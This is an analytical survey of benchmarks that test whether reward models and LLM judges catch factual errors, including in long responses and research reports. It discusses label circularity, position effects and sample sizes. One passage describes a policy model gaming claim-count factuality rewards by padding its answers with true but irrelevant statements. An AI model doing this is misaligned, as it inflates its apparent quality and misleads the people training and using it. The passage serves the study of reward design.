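Scores near 90% leave little room to distinguish better judges, and some of the remaining 10% of items may be mislabeled. If a 2026 model finds an error in the chosen response that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both missed, it is marked wrong on that item. A Stanford database with item-level results for 188 systems on Malik and colleagues' benchmark lists the full benchmark as unsaturated, but the Factuality section is close to saturated.

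Other 2026 results cover the benchmark as a whole. In May, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combined rubric scores, an overall score and automatic constraint checks without changing the underlying judges, and got the best overall result of the systems it compared. In September, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT-6 on 100 prompts, and the model picked the right response for 75 of them. Only 20 of the prompts came from Factuality, too few to show whether GPT-6 is better at facts than its predecessors.

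### The knowledge pairs of JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* pairs a model's right answer to a question with one of its wrong ones, much as Frick and colleagues did for their correctness pairs. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o's answers and kept only the questions that it got right at least once and wrong at least once. They reasoned that if a model can't answer a question consistently, it will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones.

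The errors are therefore natural, and the two responses share a style. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge, using college-level questions from MMLU-Pro with up to ten options each. The automatic checker marked some answers wrong only because of their formatting, so Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check the answers and dropped those on which the two checkers disagreed.

| Judge | Type | Knowledge | Reasoning |
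|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | Generative | 67.5% | 89.8% |
| o1-preview | Generative | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Generative | 63.0% | 69.4% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | Classifier | 63.0% | 53.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Generative | 62.3% | 66.3% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Classifier | 62.3% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative | 59.1% | 82.7% |
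| GPT-4o | Generative | 50.6% | 54.1% |

These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer judges may well do better. With 154 pairs, each knowledge score has a margin of error of nearly eight points, which is too wide to show that a classifier with 2 billion parameters judges knowledge pairs more accurately than DeepSeek-R1.

Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models are on a par with much more powerful language models, but the scoring flatters the classifiers. A generative judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and loses if its two verdicts conflict. A classifier scores each response separately, so it has only one chance to go wrong. Suppose that a judge knows the answer to a share k of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest. A classifier then scores

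k + (1 − k)/2

while a generative judge that flips a new coin each time has to be lucky twice, and scores

k + (1 − k)/4

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the classifier InternLM2-20B-Reward both score 62.3%. By these formulas, the classifier identifies the correct answer without guessing in about 25% of the pairs, and Claude does so in about 50%. Real judges don't guess at random, and if Claude favors the same confident answer in both orders, its true figure is closer to the classifier's. Still, equal scores on JudgeBench don't mean that two models are equally able to identify correct answers. GPT-4o's 50.6% is also better than it looks, because guessing can score well below 50% under this rule.

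### Judges that lack the fact

The simplest reason a judge misses a factual error is that it lacks the relevant knowledge. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, distinguish this from a second failure, in which the judge has the knowledge but hallucinates anyway. Judges are likely to lack knowledge of recent events, rare names and specialised fields. In both cases, the verdict looks as confident as any other.

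JudgeBench offers good evidence that missing knowledge matters. When o3-mini spent more effort on thinking, its score on the reasoning pairs rose by 20 points, from 69.4% to 89.8%, but its score on the knowledge pairs rose by only 4.5. A judge can work out a logic puzzle by thinking longer, while a forgotten date stays forgotten. (The division isn't perfect, since MMLU-Pro includes physics problems that take some working out.)

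Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in both roles, getting 61.0% of the knowledge questions right as a solver and 62.3% of the pairs right as a judge. GPT-4o got 48.7% and 50.6%. Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 8 and 16 points higher as judges than as solvers, presumably because a judge only had to pick the right answer from two.

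Judges also seem to miss errors that they would make themselves. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's overall accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. If a developer builds the reward model and the policy model from the same language model, the factual errors that the policy model tends to make are therefore the ones that the reward model is least likely to detect. Malik and colleagues also found a slight but statistically significant tendency for reward models to favour responses from their own base model's family.

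Larger models know more facts, and they also judge facts better. Malik and colleagues used the same preference data to train classifiers from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct. The larger classifier scored 81.3% on Factuality and the smaller one 74.3%. With versions of Tulu 3, another family of models, the larger scored 80.8% and the smaller 73.3%.

But missing knowledge doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on items it had already judged correctly, or why GPT-5.4 gained ten points from repeated ratings. Nor does it explain the gap between the two Skywork classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B, where the original scores 69.9% on Factuality and its successor 84.6%. Both started with roughly the same knowledge, so the difference must come mainly from how they learned to use it.

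### Preference data that rarely turn on facts

If the chosen response in a classifier's training pairs usually wins because it is more helpful or better organised, the classifier learns to score those qualities, regardless of what facts its base model knows. Human preferences are a weak training signal for factual accuracy, since the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues penalised factual errors much less than refusals.

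Malik and colleagues tested the effect of training data directly. They trained classifiers from five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs, in which GPT-4o chose the better response. The Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs, selected from older datasets to produce reward models that score highly on existing benchmarks such as the first RewardBench, which had no category for facts.

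| Base model | Factuality: Tulu mix | Factuality: Skywork mix | Focus: Tulu mix | Focus: Skywork mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4% | 62.5% | 76.2% | 92.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 74.3% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 72.6% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 89.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 72.4% | 60.2% | 72.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 60.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% |

In the Focus subset of RewardBench 2, the rejected responses stray from the question. With every base model, training on the Tulu mix led to higher factuality scores, by 8 to 13 points, while training on the Skywork mix led to higher focus scores. The Skywork mix also did better on safety, by 5 to 9 points. When Malik and colleagues combined the two mixes, the classifiers kept nearly all of the factuality benefit (73.3% to 76.4%) and much of the focus benefit.

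The Tulu mix has more than three times as many pairs, and Malik and colleagues found that shrinking either collection worsened the results. But size can't fully explain the difference, because the smaller collection did better on focus and safety.

A harder objection to answer is that the test may be circular, because GPT-4o chose the preferences in the Tulu mix and also did the first round of labelling for the Factuality items. This may give reward models trained on the mix an advantage, which Claude's check limits but does not remove. A test with labels from another source, such as an exam's answer key, would show how much of the 8 to 13 points comes from skill at noticing factual errors.

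Preference data also can't account for the failures of general models prompted to act as judges, which nobody trained as classifiers on either collection.

### The claim that answers the question

A judge may miss factual errors because it focuses on the wrong sentences, even if it contains the relevant knowledge and has learned to reward accuracy. This seems to have happened in the critique of the French Revolution answers, where the judge praised the structure and overlooked the historical errors. Such failures are hard to measure because most benchmarks record which response is wrong but not which claim.

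*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents JSFactCheckBench, a benchmark with labels for individual claims. The benchmark came out in October 2026 and uses 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Eleven language models wrote 170 responses, which Niwa and colleagues split into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators checked each claim against web pages from approved sources, such as government sites and newspapers, and marked it as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence.

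The annotators also marked how much each claim mattered to the question. When the question is whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, "Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge" is a main claim because it answers the question. A statement that the hospital may charge for treatment is supplementary. Only a quarter of the claims were main ones, so a judge could get most claims right and still be wrong about the answer.

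Niwa and colleagues gave six models one claim at a time, along with text from the page that the annotators had used.

| Model | Main claims | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% |

All six models did worse on the main claims, by 4 to 12 points. The gap was statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Llama-3.1-Swallow. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy over all claims, but three other models beat it on the main claims. The two groups contain nearly the same proportions of true and false claims, so the mix of labels doesn't explain the difference.

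This is indirect evidence about reward models. Niwa and colleagues told the models which claim to check, whereas a reward model has to find the important claims itself. The study therefore shows that main claims are harder to verify, but not that judges skip them. The choice of questions may also contribute to the gap. When a question is about a popular rumour, the main claim is the one that people get wrong, and the supplementary claims are often ordinary background. The gap might be smaller for questions about, say, the opening of the Suez Canal.

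The same study gives some support to the missing-knowledge explanation. Without any sources, GPT-5.1 scored 0.549 on macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally; random guessing scores 0.313. When given the deciding passage, GPT-5.1 scored 0.770, and the other five models improved by 0.15 to 0.27. Part of the improvement is an artefact of the test. About a third of the claims were labelled as unsettled by the sources, and a model can't determine whether the sources settle a claim without seeing them.

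Niwa and colleagues also tested a setup closer to the way reward models work, adding the question and the full response to the prompt. The four open models then approved nearly every claim. LLM-jp-4 had the deciding passage in both cases, but the share of claims it marked as supported rose from 54% to 93%, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.370. Although it was instructed to judge only the claim, LLM-jp-4 seems to have treated the surrounding answer as evidence that the claim was true. Macro-F1 fell much less for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, by 0.062 and 0.011. The four open models have only 8 to 12 billion parameters, but so do many classifier reward models, which always see the full response.

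Developers can avoid this by having a model check each claim and basing the reward on how many are supported, but then the score doesn't reflect how important each claim is. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines rewards of this kind, which a policy model can raise by adding true but irrelevant statements. For example, an answer about ambulance charges could earn a higher reward by mentioning that Japanese fire engines are red. The full version of one such reward therefore includes a term for relevance.

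## Testing reward models on responses of thousands of tokens

Most of the benchmarks described so far use responses of a few hundred tokens. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in seven existing benchmarks, then introduced LongJudgeBench, a collection of very long documents.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mean response, tokens | Median response, tokens |
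|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | Preferences that depend on context | 94 | 89 |
| LLMBar | Following instructions | 106 | 49 |
| PreferenceBench | Judging by given criteria | 177 | 168 |
| MT-Bench | Conversations of several turns | 194 | 142 |
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 195 | 115 |
| RewardBench 2 | Six areas, including factual errors | 312 | 265 |
| JudgeBench | Correct answers against wrong ones | 446 | 387 |
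| Long-form RewardBench | Five kinds of long response | about 3,000 | – |
| LongJudgeBench | Research reports, surveys and other long documents | 9,250 | – |

Half of the responses in RewardBench are shorter than about 90 words, counting a token as roughly three quarters of an English word. The average response in Long-form RewardBench is as long as a magazine article. The older benchmarks therefore can't show whether a reward model still detects a false sentence when thousands of tokens surround it.

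### How Long-form RewardBench is made

Huang and colleagues published Long-form RewardBench in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. Its five parts cover question answering, chat, writing, reasoning, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using documents found by a search.

More than 15 language models wrote the responses. Reasoning problems have known answers, so a rule determines which responses are correct. For every other prompt, GPT-4o wrote criteria and scored the responses against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro validated the results.

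As in RewardBench 2, an error that both labelling models miss stays in the benchmark. Length makes this worse, because a model that labels a 3,000-token response has to read all of it as carefully as the reward model under test does. In a separate experiment, described below, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often overlooks errors in the middle of long responses. If it also did so when scoring these responses, some labels will be wrong on the items that length makes hardest.

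Chen and colleagues raise the objection of circularity, since a language model produced most of the labels. GPT-4o's results don't fit this objection very well. It has the lowest overall score of the six general-purpose models in the table below, and it does best on reasoning, the only part it didn't help label. GPT-4o's choices may differ so often from labels based on its own scores because scoring a response against a list of criteria is a different task from picking the best of several long responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar inconsistency on the Factuality items of RewardBench 2, which it had helped select.

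The size of the benchmark is a little uncertain. Huang and colleagues give a total of 1,816 items, but the published scores fit a smaller number. For instance, five of the six general-purpose models score either 58.0% or 57.1% on question answering, which would match 131 and 129 correct choices out of 226 items. By the same arithmetic, RAG would have 235 items, chat 313 and writing 320, and the overall averages then imply about 450 for reasoning, for a total of roughly 1,550. Some items may have been dropped before the final scoring. With either total, the overall scores have a margin of error of about two points.

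### Whether classifiers are better at judging long responses

The scores below come from showing each model the responses together, because most models did much worse when rating responses one at a time.

| Generative reward model | Overall | Question answering | RAG | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 58.0% | 70.6% | 80.5% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
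| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 58.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% | 72.2% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 57.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 57.1% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 46.5% | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.9% | 73.1% |

Skywork-Reward-V2 3B, a classifier with 3 billion parameters, has the best overall score, 74.9%, and is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Huang and colleagues conclude that classifiers perform better than generative models, but Skywork's lead over GPT-4.1 is 0.3 points, or about five items, and could easily disappear with a different sample of prompts.

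The lead also depends on question answering, which makes up about 15% of the items if the sizes worked out above are right. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models score about 86 to 88% on it, while every other model scores about 66% or less. Without it, Skywork-Reward-V2 3B would average about 73%, compared with about 77% for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 and about 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The 20-point lead of the two Skywork models most likely comes from something in their training data, since they have the same developer and learned from much the same preference data. Being classifiers can't explain the lead, because the other classifiers don't share it. Better knowledge of facts doesn't explain it either. On the Factuality items of RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored only two points higher than Claude Opus 4, which trails the Skywork models here by about 30. The training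 data may contain questions similar to the benchmark's, or pairs in which the better response stands out in the same way. Comparing the benchmark's prompts with the training data would test the first possibility.

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reaches 90% on reasoning, so that score doesn't show that generative models as a group can reliably judge long chains of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 scores ten points lower, and the other four models in the table score between 70 and 78%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the second-weakest of the six on RAG, so its advantage on reasoning doesn't extend to long responses in general.

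(The published table also contains at least one slip. In the results for rating responses one at a time, the overall average for Claude Opus 4 is 58.9%, although its scores on the five parts are all above 66%. An average can't be lower than everything that goes into it.)

Results from another benchmark weaken the general claim about classifiers. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared reward models on research reports, mostly of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and matched the reports in each comparison for length. GPT-4.1 picked the better report in 91.9% of the 160 pairs, and Skywork-Reward-V2 3B did so in 64.4%. With three reports to choose from, however, GPT-4.1 fell to 60.1% and the Skywork model scored 65.2%. Which model does better therefore depends on the kind of document and the number of responses in each comparison, so a developer can't choose between them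 by asking which type of reward model is better on long responses.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that reward models lag significantly on long responses despite doing well elsewhere. This is true compared with the first RewardBench, where the best classifiers score above 90%, but the gap is much smaller compared with RewardBench 2. Long-form RewardBench lowers the scores of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only two to six points relative to RewardBench 2, although its responses are about ten times as long.

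These comparisons don't isolate the effect of length, because the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and their labeling methods. Subtle errors can make a benchmark of short responses harder than a benchmark of long ones in which one response is plainly worse throughout. Isolating the effect of length requires keeping the error the same and changing the amount of text around it.

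### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Huang and colleagues tested reward models on responses of thousands of tokens with a version of the needle-in-a-haystack test, which researchers normally use to check whether a language model can retrieve one sentence from a long document. In their version, the needle is an error and the haystack is the response around it.

Huang and colleagues took 100 random prompts from the benchmark, leaving out the reasoning part because an inserted sentence would interrupt the logic. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 wrote eight responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They chose Gemini because most language models fail to write much more than 1,000 tokens on request. They extended any response that fell short.

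They then made two copies of each response and inserted a false statement into one. GPT-4o wrote the statement to suit the surrounding text. They inserted a similar but true statement at the same place in the other copy. For example, one copy of a history of shipping might say that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and the other that it opened in 1871. In a second set of pairs, they inserted a harmful phrase into one copy and a harmless one into the other.

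Without the true statement, only the rejected response would contain a stray sentence, and a reward model could pick the right copy just by detecting the break in flow. The matched statements also keep the two copies close in length, whereas the chosen and rejected responses in the main benchmark differ in average length.

The number of insertions rises with the length of the response, at one per 1,000 tokens. The shortest response has one insertion, the next has two, and so on up to eight in the longest, for a total of 36 per prompt. With 100 prompts and two kinds of error, that comes to 7,200, the number of pairs that Huang and colleagues report. Each insertion therefore seems to have its own pair, so a response of 8,000 tokens yields eight pairs, each with a single error at a different place. This lets the test separate the effect of position from the effect of length.

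Huang and colleagues gave the pairs to two models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a classifier from the same year.

| | GPT-4o (generative) | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| As responses grew longer | Accuracy fairly high at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, then generally lower | Accuracy held up better |
| Position of the error | Better at the beginning and end, worse in the middle | Better towards the end |

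GPT-4o's weakness in the middle of a response matches a known failing of language models that answer questions about long documents, called "lost in the middle". The cause is probably how GPT-4o reads the response rather than missing knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the false statements itself, so it presumably had the correct facts, and moving a sentence from the first page to the third doesn't change the judge's knowledge. Training a policy model on such a judge's verdicts would penalize a false claim less halfway through a long answer than in the opening paragraph.

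The models may have coped differently with length partly because they had to read different amounts of text at once. If GPT-4o saw both copies in one prompt, as it did in the main results, it had to find the one place where two texts of 8,000 tokens differed, which the classifier never had to do.

Huang and colleagues suggest that training is one possible reason the classifier is more sensitive to errors near the end. In a preference pair, both responses follow the same prompt, so all the differences come in the later part of the text, and the classifier learns to focus there. This would explain why a classifier might ignore the prompt, but the prompt is a very small part of an 8,000-token text, and an error 1,000 tokens in is already well past it. For the explanation to hold, the classifier would have to have learned a more general tendency to focus towards the end of the text.

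Another possible explanation is how classifiers produce their scores. In most classifiers, the scoring layer takes its input from the last token of the response, so information about an early error has to persist through thousands of later tokens to affect the score, while an error in the last paragraph is close by. Language models also process text from left to right. When a false date appears near the end, the classifier has already processed the passages that contradict it, but when the date comes first, the classifier has nothing to compare it with yet. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Moving the errors within responses that mention the subject of each error only once would test the left-to-right explanation.

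### How much the test shows about real long responses

The classifier stays steady as responses get longer partly because of the test's design. The two copies differ in only one statement, so the rest of the text affects both scores about equally. A classifier gets an item right if the false statement lowers the score at all.

In practice, the responses differ in many other ways. Suppose that a false date lowers a classifier's score by 0.1, and that all the other differences between two equally good responses shift the gap between their scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. In the needle test, the classifier would be right every time. With separately written responses, it would prefer the one with the correct date only 54% of the time:

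P(0.1 + random difference > 0) = 54%

The needle test therefore measures whether an error changes the classifier's score, but a developer also needs to know whether the change is large enough. The benchmark could show this by reporting the size of the score gaps as well as the number of wins. The gaps would be easier to judge if compared with the usual spread of the classifier's scores for different responses to the same prompt.

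The errors are also planted, and reward models catch planted errors more easily than the ones models make naturally. On the other hand, a real response of 8,000 tokens with only one false statement would be unusually accurate. A judge that often misses a single false statement might still rank a response with twenty of them below a better one, because it has twenty chances to notice an error.

If each combination of length and position contains one pair per prompt, its accuracy is measured on only 100 pairs and has a margin of error of up to ten points. The broad patterns are more reliable because they draw on hundreds of pairs. But the results cover only one classifier and one generative model, GPT-4o, so they can't show what is typical of either type. Another classifier's scoring layer might work differently, and GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared.

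### Later evidence on position and length

Nobody appears to have repeated the needle test with newer reward models. The closest later experiment on position is by Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They had language models judge short answers to factual questions, along with the reasoning that led to each answer. They inserted four irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit in days, at either the start or the end of the reasoning. The statements were true in one version and false in another.

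The table shows how often each judge accepted the answers as correct. In fact, 44.8% of them were.

| Judge | No insertion | True, at the start | False, at the start | True, at the end | False, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% | 86.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 58.0% | 53.2% | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 71.6% | 88.8% | 81.8% |
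| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 10.0% |

Insertions at the start lowered the acceptance rate more than insertions at the end for all six judges. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader, who may distrust a whole argument that begins with a mistake but forgive a mistake that appears after the argument is complete.

Inserting true statements, however, produced most of the effect. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers when the reasoning was unchanged, 18.4% when four correct but irrelevant sentences were added at the start, and 23.4% when those sentences were false. Measuring the effect of falsehood requires comparing the false and true versions in the same place, as in the needle test. On that comparison, falsehood lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate by 13.4 points at the start and 9.8 at the end, and Qwen3-14B's by 4.8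 and 13.8. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the rate slightly at the start and made almost no difference at the end. The judges were clearly more sensitive to a disrupted opening, but the figures don't show that they were better at noticing false statements there.

Tu and colleagues also gave their judges a different task from the one in the needle test. They asked whether the final answer was correct, so a judge was right to ignore a false remark about the Earth's orbit. Their experiment had no insertions in the middle, where GPT-4o had done worst. It adds to the evidence that position influences a judge, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the specific patterns that Huang and colleagues found.

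In a newer study of response length, Chen and colleagues tested four models as judges, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on the six datasets in LongJudgeBench. They sorted each dataset by response length, divided it into four equal groups and calculated each judge's accuracy in every group.

| Dataset | Mean length, tokens | Accuracy as length increased |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | Generally fell |
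| Research reports, plain text | 18,013 | Highest in the second-shortest group |
| Research reports, original documents | 10,131 | Generally fell |
| Medical reviews | 4,764 | No clear pattern |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | Didn't fall; rose for some judges |
| Long chains of reasoning | 3,053 | Generally fell |

Judges did worse on longer responses in three of the six datasets. The typical length of a dataset's responses doesn't explain which three, since accuracy fell on the chains of reasoning, which are the shortest of the six, but not on the medical reviews or the creative writing, which are longer. The type of task is a more plausible explanation. To decide whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer, a judge has to follow it to the end, and every extra step is another chance to lose track of the argument. A reader can often form a fair opinion of a story's style from a few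 pages, and the rest of the story may only add evidence for that opinion.

This is weaker evidence about length than the needle test, because the experimenters didn't control what went into the longer responses. A model may write more when the question is harder, so accuracy could fall with length even if length itself did no harm. Some of the groups are also small. The reasoning dataset has 316 items, so each group has about 79 and a margin of error of around 11 points, although the downward trend is more convincing because it appears for four judges. The results do show that judges don't always become less accurate as responses get longer.

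The judge may also have to read long material alongside the response. *LongRM* (2025) found that the accuracy of strong reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters, fell below 50% once the whole context exceeded 4,000 tokens. The Skywork classifier stayed steady at 8,000 tokens, but on a different task. In a needle pair, the judge has to react to one sentence, and the sentence before it often provides all the context needed. When a response depends on a long document earlier in the prompt, the judge has to connect passages that are thousands of tokens apart. A reward model can do well at the first task and fail at the second, so knowing that it handles 8,000 tokens is of little use to a developer who doesn't know where those tokens are.

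### Whether reward models need long training examples

Developers train most reward models on preference pairs far shorter than 3,000 tokens, because public datasets contain pairs of that length. If reward models have to see long responses in training to judge them well, developers will need new data, which cost more to label and take more memory to train on. Huang and colleagues therefore tested whether the length of training examples matters.

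They first made new prompts by instruction back-translation, in which a language model reads an existing text and writes an instruction that the text could be a response to. This is a convenient way to get prompts for long responses, since the original text shows that a long response is possible. They then produced responses and labels by the same process as for the benchmark, which gave 30,000 preference pairs. They divided the pairs into four groups by length, trained classifiers and generative reward models on each group, and tested all the models on Long-form RewardBench.

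The classifiers scored about the same whichever group they were trained on. The generative models tended to do better after training on longer examples. Their scores also depended heavily on the base model, and those built on Qwen did much better than those built on Llama. Huang and colleagues conclude that classifiers generalise better than generative models trained on the same data, and that a classifier can judge long responses without having trained on any.

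The difference between the two types makes sense given how they work. A generative model that compares responses has to process several long texts together, find the differences between them and write a verdict. If its training examples all fitted into a few hundred tokens, it was never trained to do this with long texts. A classifier doesn't compare responses, so a longer response changes its task less.

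The experiment does not rule out other explanations. If the groups have similar numbers of pairs, the longest group contains far more text than the shortest, so the generative models may have gained as much from the amount of training text as from the length of each example. The groups may also differ in subject, since short and long responses are likely to come from different kinds of instructions, and the longer groups may simply resemble the benchmark more closely. Training on the same responses cut to different lengths would keep the subjects constant, though the labels might no longer be right for the shortened versions.

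A flat result for the classifiers doesn't necessarily mean that they learned to check facts and follow an argument across many pages from short examples. They could have produced the same result by learning to recognise tidy formatting and a confident tone, which look much the same in a response of 300 tokens as in one of 3,000. The same process labelled the training pairs and most of the benchmark, so any surface feature that GPT-4o favoured in the training pairs would also raise benchmark scores. The results support using short preference data to train classifiers that have to do well on this benchmark. It is harder to tell from the scores whether those classifiers can follow a long argument, because the training-length experiment didn't vary the errors or the style of the responses independently.

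## Testing judges on research reports and other long documents

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds, with citations. A judge of such a report has to detect omissions as well as false sentences, and detecting omissions requires some idea of what a complete answer would contain. For example, a report on the risks of shipping goods through the Suez Canal could be accurate in every sentence and still be poor because it omits the container ship that blocked the canal in 2021.

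The judge also has to check whether the sections fit together, and whether a number in the summary matches the one ten pages later. A cited source may not exist or may not support the claim, and most judges can't open sources to check. Reports also describe recent events, and if these happened after the judge's training data ends, true statements about them can look invented.

Chen and colleagues describe a report whose breadth misled a judge. The user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule when the molecule's orientation is unknown. Most of the report's roughly 12,000 tokens covered the general use of simulation software, and only a few sentences dealt with the direction of the field. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. This gap alone doesn't show that the judge ranks reports badly, because a judge that overrates every report by the same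 amount can still rank them correctly. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether judges get the ranking right.

### Where the labels in DeepResearch RewardBench come from

DeepResearch RewardBench, by Liu and colleagues, has 866 reports in 331 comparisons (160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four). Agents and search-equipped language models from 19 families wrote the reports to answer questions from two older benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and ResearcherBench. Liu and colleagues kept each benchmark's scoring method.

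For DeepResearch Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes detailed criteria under four headings (comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability). It then scores both the report and a high-quality reference report against them. The final score is

report's score / (report's score + reference's score)

so a report that matches the reference gets 0.5, or 50 on a scale of 100. On the question of how the world's wealthiest governments invest, the chosen report got 55.3 and the rejected one 48.0.

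For ResearcherBench, people with training in AI listed the points that a good answer should cover and gave each a weight. OpenAI's o3-mini decides whether a report covers each point. One question calls for a comparison of two ways to improve a small language model: reinforcement learning, and distillation, which trains the small model on a larger one's outputs. The points for this question have a total weight of 18. The chosen report covered points worth 10 and scored 55.6 out of 100, while the rejected report covered points worth 6 and scored 33.3.

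Liu and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the reports were within 10% of each other in length, not counting web links, so that a judge couldn't score well by picking the longest. They also dropped the easiest comparisons, those with a score gap of more than 10 points on DeepResearch Bench or 30 on ResearcherBench. For DeepResearch Bench, the scores under at least three of the four headings had to rank the reports in the same order as the overall score. For ResearcherBench, a second model, K2-Thinking, had to rank them in the same order as o3-mini.

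Three annotators, all with doctorates or working towards them, then independently ranked the reports in each comparison. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their differences, and Liu and colleagues discarded the cases they could not settle. Because the annotators used the same rubrics as the models, their agreement shows that the models applied the rubrics sensibly, but it is weaker evidence that a researcher with the same question would prefer the chosen report.

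Neither scoring method gives a separate score for factual accuracy, genuine citations or consistency between sections. A report with a false statistic can therefore win if it covers more of the expected points.

### Scores on pairs, and why judges lost

The scores below are for pairs of reports. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Type | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 91.9% |
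| Kimi K2 | Generative | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Generative | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Generative | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative | 75.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Classifier | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 66.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | Classifier | 64.4% |
| ArmoRM | Classifier | 58.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Generative | 50.3% |

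(The paper also prints an average for each judge, but the averages don't follow from the other columns. Weighting GPT-4.1's scores by the number of comparisons gives 64.7%, and the printed figure is 71.3%.)

With 160 pairs, the margins of error are about four points for GPT-4.1 and seven for the classifiers, so the large generative models have a clear lead. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge, also writes out its judgments but does no better than chance.

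To find out why judges fail, Liu and colleagues read 52 wrong verdicts by Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20 hard cases.

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The judge weighed qualities that the rubric doesn't count | 63.5% |
| The judge lacked a fact and took a true statement for a false one | 7.7% |
| The judge overlooked or excused missing or invented citations | 7.7% |
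| The judge took length and layout for depth | 7.7% |
| Other, all of them empty reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% |

It is hard to call the largest group errors, because the judges never saw the rubrics. In the question about small language models, the rubric gives 6 of its 18 points for reasons why distillation works better. The chosen report covered all of those reasons and the rejected one covered none. All three judges picked the rejected report, which had newer sources and concrete results from reinforcement learning. Even a judge with perfect knowledge and unlimited patience could have done the same, since a researcher who had already decided to use reinforcement learning might well prefer that report.

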